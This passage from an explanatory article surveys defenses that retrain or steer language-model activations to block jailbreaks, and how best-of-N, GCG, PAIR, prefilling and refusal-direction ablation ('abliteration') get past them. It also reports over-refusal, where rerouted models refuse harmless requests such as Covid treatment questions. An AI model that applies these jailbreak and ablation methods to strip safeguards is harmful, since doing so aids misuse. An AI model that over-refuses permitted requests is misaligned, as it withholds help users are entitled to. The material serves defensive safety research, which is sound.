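# How representation-level refusal defenses hold up against cheap black-box brute force

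## Refusal, internal activations and repeated attempts

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Companies further train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to hold a conversation and to refuse requests for things like malware or weapons. People keep finding ways around those refusals, and researchers keep proposing defenses, including representation-level defenses, which change or constrain the numbers inside the network as it computes an answer. Most other safeguards inspect the text that goes in or comes out.

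### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A model's first and longest stage of training uses internet text, which contains a good deal of objectionable material (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, people compare answers and the training makes the preferred kind more probable. In refusal training, the examples include enough harmful requests that the model learns to recognize such requests and refuse them.

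Refusal training makes a model less likely to give a harmful answer but leaves its ability to write one mostly in place. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), who introduced the defense called circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that the internal states that lead to harmful text stay reachable once a prompt, known as a jailbreak, has got past the initial refusal. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a role-play or an appeal to authority, and others are strings of near-gibberish found by a computer search.

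*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) divides defenses into system-level and model-level. System-level defenses, such as filters on prompts and answers, add checks around the model without changing it, while model-level defenses alter the model itself. Refusal training and circuit breakers are both model-level defenses, but refusal training corrects the model's output text, whereas circuit breakers act on the internal activations that precede it.

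### Activations, layers and the residual stream

The model receives a prompt as a row of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a part called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ is

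$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ stands for the vector once the attention part has made its addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Later layers read what earlier layers wrote, and whatever a layer writes stays there unless another layer removes it. The numbers in the stream at a given layer and token are activations.

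After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. It can pick the most likely token each time (greedy decoding) or sample from these probabilities, with a setting called temperature that controls how random the choice is. With sampling, the same prompt may produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

Since the layers communicate by adding vectors, researchers have looked for concepts represented as directions. If a unit vector $\phi$ represents a concept, the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures roughly how strongly the concept is present in the activations $h$. Adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should strengthen the concept, and replacing $h$ with $h - \phi\phi^\top h$ removes it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal in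 each of 13 open chat models. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the idea of concepts as directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also warn that a direction that can steer refusal need not be a model's only or complete representation of it.

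A developer can steer a model by adding, removing or rescaling a direction in its activations while it runs, which leaves its weights (its learned parameters) unchanged. Alternatively, the developer can retrain the weights to change the activations. Representation rerouting, the main form of circuit breaker, does this for the activations that accompany harmful text.

Defenses that act on internal representations are attractive because a text filter has to recognize every way a request can be disguised. Zou, Phan and colleagues argue that the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on the attack that elicited it, so a defense that acts on the representation should work even against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Repeated attempts are a fair test of this strong claim. If it held without exception, an attacker would gain nothing by trying ten thousand rewordings of a request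 instead of one.

### What an attacker can see

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, can observe its activations, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. The other two levels are black-box, meaning the attacker can't see inside the model. In the first, the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, and can use them to tell whether a new wording has made a harmful answer more likely, even when the reply is still a refusal. In the second, the attacker sees only the generated text.

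A customer who pays to send prompts to a company's hosted model can count on getting the generated text back. Some services also return probabilities, while others restrict them. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) mentions this restriction in describing an advantage of its attack, which needs neither probabilities nor gradients. In 2024, some hosted models, including Claude, also let customers write the first words of the model's reply.

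Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, by contrast, has white-box access from the start and little need to try prompts repeatedly. Arditi and colleagues showed that a simple edit to the weights could nearly eliminate refusal in several models. Brute force through prompts therefore matters most for hosted models, though researchers often measure it on open models that they treat as closed.

Two attacks appear in nearly every evaluation of a defense. One is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced. It appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses gradients to find token swaps that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Building the string requires white-box access, but strings built on open models sometimes work on closed ones.

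*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which a second language model writes a jailbreak in ordinary prose, then revises it using the target's reply and a verdict on that reply. PAIR needs access only to the text the target generates.

Chao and colleagues limited PAIR to 90 queries per request, while their GCG runs used about 256,000 (500 rounds of 512 candidate strings).

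How much an attack adapts to the defense matters as much as the attacker's access. A static attack is fixed in advance, and is often a list of prompts that broke an earlier model. An adaptive attack is designed for the defense under test, or adjusts itself using the defense's responses. Nasr and colleagues tested prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after untrusted text to protect an AI assistant from instructions hidden in documents it reads. Static attacks from a benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that used feedback from the defended system succeeded more than 95% of the time.

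GCG and PAIR are only partly adaptive. Both use feedback from the target model, but neither accounts for how a particular defense works, and Nasr and colleagues do not accept an off-the-shelf run of such a method as an adaptive evaluation. A best-of-N attack, which sends up to N random variants of one request, uses even less feedback, since it relies on the target's responses only to determine when to stop.

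### Counting successes

By early 2024, papers on automated jailbreaking were using at least nine different test set-ups, and Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench to replace them with one. It consists of 510 harmful behaviors for an attack to elicit and a fixed scoring procedure. The 200 "standard" behaviors are plain requests with no accompanying document or image, and the 159 in the test portion have become a common benchmark. For each behavior, the attack supplies one or more prompts, the target model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as harmful.

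A judge can be a person, a language model or a purpose-built classifier. For most behaviors, HarmBench uses a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned as a judge. It counts an attempt as a success if the tested model carried out the behavior or clearly tried to. A malicious program with a bug still counts, because a test of safeguards should not give a model credit for incompetence.

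The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of test prompts that succeed. HarmBench uses greedy decoding for the target model, so each prompt gets one fixed answer. This saves computation but removes the random variation that an attacker could exploit by repeating a prompt.

To describe that person's prospects, researchers add the number of attempts to the measure. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses ASR@1 for the rate when the attacker tries each request once, and ASR@N for the rate when the attacker may try up to N times. For $n$ harmful requests,

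$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one of } N \text{ attempts on request } i \text{ succeeds}\big],$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. This is a fraction of requests and not of answers, a point that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes explicitly. If every request gets through exactly once in ten thousand tries, ASR@10,000 is 100%, even though the model refused 99.99% of the time.

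Two models with the same ASR@1 can have very different ASR@N, so trying each request once is not enough to distinguish them. For example, two models could both have an ASR@1 of 1%. In the first, one request in every hundred always works and the rest never do, so the rate is still 1% after 90 attempts per request. In the second, each attempt at any request has an independent 1% chance of working. The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is then $1-(1-p)^N$ with $p = 0.01$, which is about 60% for 90 attempts.

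Real models lie somewhere between the two, because some requests are harder than others and attempts are seldom fully independent. The formula also applies only if the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment in which the stored answers were all genuine but amounted to one attempt copied many times, so the formula no longer described an attacker's search. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, recommends that evaluators choose their numbers of attempts beforehand and report success at each, since a single-attempt figure can understate the exposure.

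Circuit breakers did very well in their first published tests. Zou, Phan and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, before and after applying representation rerouting. The success rate fell from 12.4% to 1.2% for plain requests, from 18.7% to 7.5% for PAIR attacks, and from 44.5% to 2.5% for GCG attacks.

Other models have resisted first attempts just as well. When Hughes and colleagues tried each of the 159 HarmBench requests once on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of 2024, the success rates were 0.6% and 0%. With up to 10,000 random variants of each request, the rates rose to 78% and 50%. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, a run with up to 100 variants per request reached a success rate of 50% and cost $9. At the same price per attempt, a run with up to 10,000 variants per request would cost at most $900.

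The 1% or 2% of attempts that still get past a representation-level defense may come from a few requests that always succeed, in which case an attacker gains little by retrying. Or most requests may have a small chance of succeeding on each new attempt.

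## Defenses that retrain internal representations

Representation rerouting, which Zou and colleagues published in June 2024, adds a second defense to a chat model that already refuses most plain harmful requests. If a jailbreak gets past the refusal and the model starts a harmful answer, it no longer produces the activations that would normally let it continue, so it refuses or outputs nonsense. Later researchers have mostly altered the training objective or used the method as a baseline to improve on.

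### How representation rerouting works

Training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful material. To produce it, Zou and colleagues asked an uncensored language model for short harmful requests and answers in a wide range of categories. They discarded any example worded too much like a HarmBench behavior, to keep test material out of the training data. The retain set contains text that the model should handle as it did before. It includes ordinary conversations from UltraChat, harmless questions that sound dangerous (from XSTest, a test of exaggerated refusals) and, for Llama-3, examples of proper refusals.

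Training also needs the original model, whose weights never change, and a copy with low-rank adapters, which are a standard way to fine-tune with less compute. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapter is a product $BA$ of two much smaller matrices. The copy computes with $W + BA$, and training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. Zou and colleagues chose adapters because they made training more stable and preserved more of the model's other abilities than changing $W$ directly.

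At each step, both versions read the same harmful text $x_H$ and the same harmless text $x_R$. Write $h(x)$ for the original's activations on a text at a chosen layer and $\tilde h(x)$ for the copy's. The rerouting loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h(x_H)\cdot \tilde h(x_H)}{\|h(x_H)\|_2\,\|\tilde h(x_H)\|_2}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The copy starts out identical to the original, so the similarity starts at 1, and training drives it toward 0. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, so moving the vectors past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss any further.

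The retain loss is the straight-line distance between the two versions' activations on harmless text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \|h(x_R) - \tilde h(x_R)\|_2.$$

This is zero only when the copy's vector matches the original in both length and direction. The rerouting loss depends only on the angle between the two vectors. Zou and colleagues noticed that the vectors for harmful text often grew much longer after training, although the loss does not reward length.

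Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, and the weights shift as it goes on. At step $t$ of $T$,

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

At the start of training, almost all the weight is on the rerouting loss. The retain loss gains weight steadily, and at the last step both have a weight of $\alpha/2$. The two losses can still differ in influence at that point, because the rerouting loss is a cosine, which can't exceed 1, while the retain loss is a distance between activation vectors, which can. For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, compared activations at layers 10 and 20, and trained for 150 steps with 16 examples in each batch. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU, and the resulting model needs no more compute to run than the original.

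These formulas require harmful activations to leave their old direction but don't specify where they should end up. A space with thousands of dimensions has a great many directions at right angles to any given one, which is why a rerouted model so often produces gibberish when the mechanism acts. Zou and colleagues also tried specifying a destination. Pushing the activations toward a fixed random direction, as an earlier method for unlearning dangerous knowledge does, failed to converge on Llama-3. Pushing them toward a new random vector with positive entries at each step did converge, but the average success rate over six attacks was 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral-7B, a second open model, the fixed random direction had a lower attack success rate than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%) but reduced conversational quality more. They left routing harmful activations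 toward refusal for later work.

### Why the training uses answers without requests

This recipe is harder to apply to a model such as Llama-3, which enters a state that leads to refusal when it reads a harmful request. If the circuit breaker set contained only harmful requests and their answers, training would mostly disrupt that state, which is worth keeping. Training should disrupt the state the model enters after a jailbreak has worked, when it is already writing the harmful answer.

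Zou and colleagues therefore remove the request and keep the answer. With no request to refuse, the model processes the harmful text much as if it were writing it. Adding these examples cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3 from 5.8% to 2.5%. The retain set includes refusals to preserve the model's existing behavior. Leaving them out lowered the success rate further, to 0.6%, but made the model worse at ordinary conversation.

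Zou and colleagues call the method "attack-agnostic" because they claim that the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on the attack. If so, the model needs no training against particular attacks. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, trains the model on examples of an attack until it learns to resist them. For the adversarially trained model in their comparison, Zou and colleagues use R2D2, a version of Mistral-7B that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG strings. Such a model may do well against the attack it was trained on but poorly against others.

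A harmful answer takes many tokens, so rerouting can interrupt it at many points. If the activations behind the answer are similar whatever prompt led to it, training needs to cover only the kinds of harmful output, which are fewer and easier to define than all the inputs that might elicit them.

Zou and colleagues divided the training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. On Llama-3, protection was strong in the category a model had trained on and weaker in the others. Training on a narrow category, such as cybercrime, carried over less well than training on a broad one. Developers therefore still have to anticipate which kinds of harm to include in training, even though they no longer have to anticipate attacks.

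The other experiment measured activations in the rerouted Mistral model as it read the opening words of an answer about making an illegal drug. With the drug's name spelled normally, the activations turned sharply away from the original model's before the rerouted model wrote anything. With hyphens between the letters, the angle changed only slightly, and clear signs of disruption appeared after the model began to write. This trivial change in spelling delayed the circuit breaker but didn't disable it. An attacker who sends thousands of random respellings is searching for one that delays it long enough to get a harmful answer.

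### The results of June 2024

Zou and colleagues compared models with and without rerouting on plain HarmBench requests and under nine attacks, several of which work through text alone. "Manual" means jailbreaks that people wrote and shared, "TAP-T" means prompts that an automated attack built against another model, and "multilingual" means translations into six languages. AutoDAN automatically searches for readable jailbreaks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. The embedding attack feeds the model optimized vectors that need not correspond to any token, and the representation attack adds a direction to the activations to suppress refusal, so both require white-box access.

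The table gives attack success rates in percent, followed by two capability scores. MT-Bench is a conversation score out of 10, and Open LLM is the average of six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rerouted | Cygnet | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | Mistral-7B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
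| Manual | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 |
| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Multilingual | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Embedding | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
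| Representation | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 |
| **Average** | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |
| Open LLM | 68.8 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 |

With rerouting, the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and capability scores barely changed. Rerouting also did better overall than R2D2, an adversarial training method, on Mistral. R2D2 was stronger against translations and GCG, the attack it had trained on, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR and TAP-T, and its MT-Bench score fell by more than a fifth.

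The averages somewhat overstate the defense's benefit against an attacker who is a customer sending prompts. Prefilling, embedding and representation attacks account for about two thirds of the original Llama-3's 38.1% average, and none of them is possible through an ordinary chat window. Across the other seven tests, the average still fell sharply, from 17.8% to 2.4%. The embedding results were also the first in the table to fail. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) disputed them within weeks in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

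Rerouting reduced PAIR's success rate less than any other attack's on both models, by a factor of 2.5 on Llama-3 and 3 on Mistral. PAIR is also the only attack in the table that rewrites its prompts in response to the target's text replies. Zou and colleagues had chosen their training settings by testing against static attacks from HarmBench's validation set, and they designed the defense only for single-turn conversations. None of these numbers is an ASR@N for large N, and Hughes and colleagues later got past circuit breakers with best-of-N sampling.

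Zou and colleagues also extended the method beyond text prompts. They applied it to a model that takes images, then attacked the model with images built using gradients and meant to make it comply. The method reduced compliance under this attack from 91.0% to 14.3%. They also tested an AI agent by forcing it to begin its reply with a call to a software tool. There, the method reduced the share of harmful requests the agent carried out from 82% to 14%.

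Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier, called a probe, that reads the activations without altering them and stops the model as soon as any token of the answer looks harmful. They trained it on the same data as rerouting and set its threshold so that both defenses refused about equally often on harmless prompts. Across five tests on Llama-3, the average attack success rate was 32.6% with no defense, 9.0% with the simplest probe, 6.8% with a slightly larger one and 3.1% with rerouting. Monitoring the activations throughout the answer was therefore enough to get most of rerouting's benefit. However, the attacks did not target the probe, and an attacker who knew about it might do better.

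### Cygnet

Cygnet is a version of Llama-3-8B from Gray Swan AI, where Zou and several coauthors worked. It combines circuit breakers with other methods of representation control, which they don't describe further. The attack success rate against Cygnet was zero in nine of the ten tests, and its capability scores were higher than the original model's.

Those scores suggest that rerouting explains only part of Cygnet's results. Cygnet scored 81.0 on a standard test of grade-school mathematics, compared with 78.6 for the original model and 78.5 for the model with rerouting alone. There is no obvious reason why disrupting harmful text should improve mathematics, so something else in Cygnet's training must account for the difference. Zou and colleagues do not specify the additional methods, the data or the settings, so nobody outside the company can tell from the paper how much circuit breakers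 contributed to the row of zeros. In the discussion under *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post from the research group Confirm Labs, one commenter guessed that Cygnet had also received other safety training, and said that someone had jailbroken it in three hours.

### Other ways to train the activations

Rerouting leaves the destination of harmful activations open. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, try to supply one. Their method, Representation Bending or RepBend, also fine-tunes a copy with low-rank adapters, but with a loss of four terms:

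$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\|\tilde h(x_R)-h(x_R)\|_2 \;-\; \alpha\|\tilde h(x_H)-h(x_H)\|_2 \;-\; \beta\, C \;+\; \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}.$$

The first term keeps activations on safe text (including refusals of harmful requests) close to the original, much like the retain loss. The term with $\alpha$ pushes activations on harmful text away from the original, measured by distance rather than by angle as in rerouting. $C$ is the average cosine similarity among the copy's activations for different harmful requests. Rewarding a higher $C$ aligns those activations in one direction, which Yousefpour and colleagues intend to be a direction of refusal. The KL term penalizes changes in the copy's next-token probabilities on safe text, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

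Distance has no maximum, unlike an angle, so training can always lower this loss by moving the copy's harmful activations further away. Training therefore never converges, and the developer has to choose when to stop it.

The black-box tests of RepBend used five fixed collections of prompts: HarmBench's plain requests, three sets of ready-made jailbreaks, and a set of requests that another model had reworded to be more persuasive. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate averaged 3.0% against RepBend, 6.6% against the circuit-breaker model that Zou and colleagues had released, and 2.9% against a circuit-breaker model that Yousefpour and colleagues trained on their own data. On these prompts, better data explains the improvement at least as well as the new loss does.

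The new loss made more difference on Mistral-7B and in white-box attacks. On Mistral-7B, RepBend averaged 3.5% in the black-box tests, compared with 13.9% for the retrained circuit breakers. In three white-box attacks on Llama-3, the averages were 3.3% and 18.0%. Yousefpour and colleagues also tested Negative Preference Optimization, which trains a model's outputs rather than its activations. On Llama-3, it had the lowest black-box average of all, 1.1%, but averaged 26.5% in the white-box attacks. A defense can evidently look excellent against fixed prompts without targeting internal representations.

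In these tests, the released circuit-breaker model complied with 13.4% of HarmBench's plain requests, while the original paper by Zou and colleagues reported 1.2%. The two teams may have used different selections of behaviors. Whatever the cause, such a large gap for a single model makes it unwise to rank defenses by comparing numbers from different papers.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, take a different approach to the activations. Latent adversarial training (LAT) has no target for them at all. It attacks them during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Split the model into a first part $f$, which turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns activations into text. For each harmful request, with a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$, a search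 first finds the disturbance $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the refusal likely despite that disturbance:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbances used in training. Earlier versions of the method used disturbances chosen only to make the good answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues call their version targeted because they choose disturbances to produce a specific bad answer. They disturb four layers spread through the network, only at the prompt positions. They also combine the method with ordinary refusal training and with similar attacks on the input vectors.

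The hope behind LAT is similar to the one behind rerouting. Many different prompts may push the activations in similar ways, so a model that withstands the worst push of a given size should also withstand prompts nobody has tried, provided their effect stays within the range it was trained on. Sheshadri and colleagues also hypothesized that LAT removes the mechanisms behind harmful behavior, and they describe their results as supporting this idea but not confirming it.

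On Llama-3-8B, refusal training with LAT lowered the success rate of PAIR from 8.9% to 3.3%, of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%, and of plain requests from 8.6% to zero. Refusal training without LAT also eliminated success on plain requests but raised PAIR's success rate to 14.3%, so the benefit against PAIR came from LAT's attacks on the model's internal vectors. Performance on other tasks fell only slightly with LAT. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 63.8% to 61.3%, the conversation score fell by about 1%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. The 99.8% figure comes from searching the replies for stock refusal phrases, so a gibberish reply would count as an answer.

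LAT's 3.3% under PAIR can't be compared directly with the 7.5% for circuit breakers because the tests were not equally hard. The undefended model scored 8.9% in one paper and 18.7% in the other. Sheshadri and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-4o and, after reading replies, estimated that in some cases most of the successes it recorded were false positives. They also jailbroke their defended model by hand.

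A third alternative borrows from contrastive learning, a technique that trains a network to place similar things close together and dissimilar things far apart. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that neither rerouting nor RepBend explicitly separates the new harmful activations from the new harmless ones. Their triplet loss does. Let $c$ be the average of the copy's activations over the harmful texts in a batch, and $d$ a distance that combines length and angle. The loss has a harmful part and a harmless part:

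$$\mathcal{L}_H = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(\tilde h(x_H), c) - d(\tilde h(x_H), h(x_H)) + m_H\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(\tilde h(x_R), h(x_R)) - d(\tilde h(x_R), c) + m_R\big).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_H$ reaches zero once a harmful text's new activations are closer to the harmful cluster than to their old position by at least the margin $m_H$. The loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ reaches zero once a harmless text's new activations are closer to their old position than to the harmful cluster by at least $m_R$. These margins give training a stopping point, which RepBend lacks. Simko and colleagues also penalize changes in output probabilities for harmless text. In one version, they insert a small trainable module that, like LAT, disturbs the activations to produce harmful answers. They use the results as harder training examples.

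The tests of attack success were all white-box. Against REINFORCE-GCG, a stronger descendant of GCG, the success rate on Llama-3-8B was 52.5% for the original model, 13.8% for the released circuit breakers, 11.3% for RepBend and zero for triplet training. The embedding attack, with the best of six configurations for each behavior, was much harder to stop. Its success rate was 90.2% against circuit breakers and 65.9% against triplet training according to HarmBench's judge. The rates for the same runs were 29.3% and 12.2% according to a stricter judge, largely because many of the replies began by complying and then became incoherent.

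Simko and colleagues do not report a black-box success rate for triplet training, but one of their experiments is relevant to brute force. They randomly changed the capitalization of harmful prompts and answers, as best-of-N attacks do, and also translated them into five languages. They compared how far each defense moved the activations of the altered text and the plain text. A ratio of 1 means the defense moved both equally, and a ratio near 0 means it moved the altered text's activations very little by comparison. For circuit breakers, the ratio ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 across the languages and was 0.76 for random capitals, the lowest of the six. With random capitals, the ratio was 0.92 for triplet training and 0.90 for RepBend.

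Simko and colleagues made five capitalized variants of each behavior but only one translation per language. Their overall score counts the variant that a defense moves least, so some of the gap may come from the extra tries. A ratio of 0.76 also doesn't measure how often a model gives a harmful answer. Still, it is direct evidence that the activations behind a harmful text depend on more than its meaning, because odd capitalization alone weakens the defense's effect.

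### The cost in refused harmless requests

MT-Bench and the Open LLM tests contain few harmless questions that a model might mistake for dangerous ones, so they can miss over-refusal. Zou and colleagues checked for it with 500 harmless English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain phrases or, for the rerouted models, if its text was improbable enough to suggest gibberish. Rerouting raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. They reported that Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6%.

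*Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports a much larger increase in refusals on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that mention things a model may associate with harm. On a sample of 200 of them, refusals rose from 4% for Llama-3 to 38.5% for the rerouted model. After readers asked why this differed so much from the WildChat result, one of the post's authors, who comments as tbenthompson, ran five models on both collections. The table shows these refusal rates alongside the original ones.

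| | WildChat, original test (500 prompts) | WildChat, repeat test (200 prompts) | OR-Bench (200 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2% | 5.5% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B, rerouted | 6.2% | 9% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.6% | 20% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not tested | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The WildChat figures held up reasonably well, so the disagreement is about what they measure. tbenthompson read the replies and found that most "refusals" on WildChat had little to do with danger, such as when Claude declined to write about copyrighted characters or asked what the user meant. The comparison with Claude 3 Opus therefore understated how much rerouting increases false alarms about harm. On OR-Bench, where nearly every refusal is such a false alarm, the rerouted model refused four times as often as Opus.

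Single words seemed to trigger refusals in the rerouted model. It refused a request for help getting treatment for Covid "without breaking the law". It also refused to respond to someone who mentioned that a neighbor dealt drugs and liked guns, while the original Llama-3 offered sympathy.

One commenter who objected to the post thought it acceptable for a model to refuse a request for help installing Python that made a point of disclaiming illicit activity. Another pointed out that the rerouted model also caught harmful requests in French and ones with no alarming words, so it was doing more than matching vocabulary. Both points are fair, but neither makes the Covid refusal a good answer. How much the extra refusals matter depends on the service. Judging by WildChat, a typical user would notice a few more in every hundred requests, whereas someone whose work touches on crime, medicine or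 security would run into them constantly.

Some of the fall in the success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% may reflect over-refusal rather than greater robustness. As tbenthompson observed, the easiest way to make a model harder to jailbreak is to make it refuse more of everything. He nonetheless called the circuit breakers paper a major step forward in defense.

Over-refusal seems to depend heavily on which harmless prompts a model sees in training, and a developer can correct much of it by choosing them better. In the RepBend experiments, Yousefpour and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, some of which imitate the form of jailbreaks. The original Llama-3 complied with 92.0% of them and the released circuit-breaker model with 52.4%. The released model did as well as the original on XSTest, but XSTest had been part of its retain set. When Yousefpour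 and colleagues trained their own circuit-breaker model on data that included WildJailbreak samples, it complied with 89.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, the same as the RepBend model.

Black-box attacks also succeeded less often against the retrained circuit breakers (2.9%) than against the released ones (6.6%), so resistance to those fixed prompts did not require the extra refusals. However, the three white-box attacks succeeded more often against the retrained model (18.0%) than against the released one (10.2%).

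RepBend can make a model worse at math, though its first tests did not show this. Yousefpour and colleagues reported that it lowered Llama-3's average score on eight capability tests by about one point. But when Simko and colleagues tested the released model, its accuracy on grade-school math problems had fallen from 75% to 49%. Some of its answers began with correct arithmetic and then broke off into fragments of words, much as harmful answers do when a circuit breaker acts. The Mistral version of RepBend showed no such loss.

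## Defenses built on the refusal direction

Representation rerouting adds a second barrier behind a model's refusals, while other defenses use the refusal direction to strengthen the refusals themselves. A developer can train the model to keep refusing when this direction is missing, or push activations along it while the model runs.

### Finding, removing and adding the direction

Arditi and colleagues find the direction by comparing averages. They run a model on a set of harmful prompts, $D_{\text{harm}}$, and a set of harmless ones, $D_{\text{safe}}$, and record the activations $h_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$ just before the reply begins. The direction is the difference in means:

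$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harm}}} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{safe}}} h_\ell(x).$$

Each combination of a layer and one of the last few token positions gives a different candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues drop any candidate that fails to cause refusals when they add it, or that disturbs the model's behavior on harmless prompts. They scale the best remaining candidate to length 1 and call it $\hat r$.

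Directional ablation removes the refusal direction $\hat r$ by replacing each activation $h$ with $h - \hat r\,\hat r^\top h$ at every layer and every token. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) found that an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 3.8% of plain harmful requests before ablation and about 85% after it. Adding the direction instead makes a model refuse harmless requests.

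An attacker can also make the removal permanent by replacing every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W$. The model then cannot write along $\hat r$, and no extra code is needed at run time. Hobbyists call this "abliteration", and according to Muhamed and colleagues, public sites host thousands of models with their refusals removed.

### More than one direction

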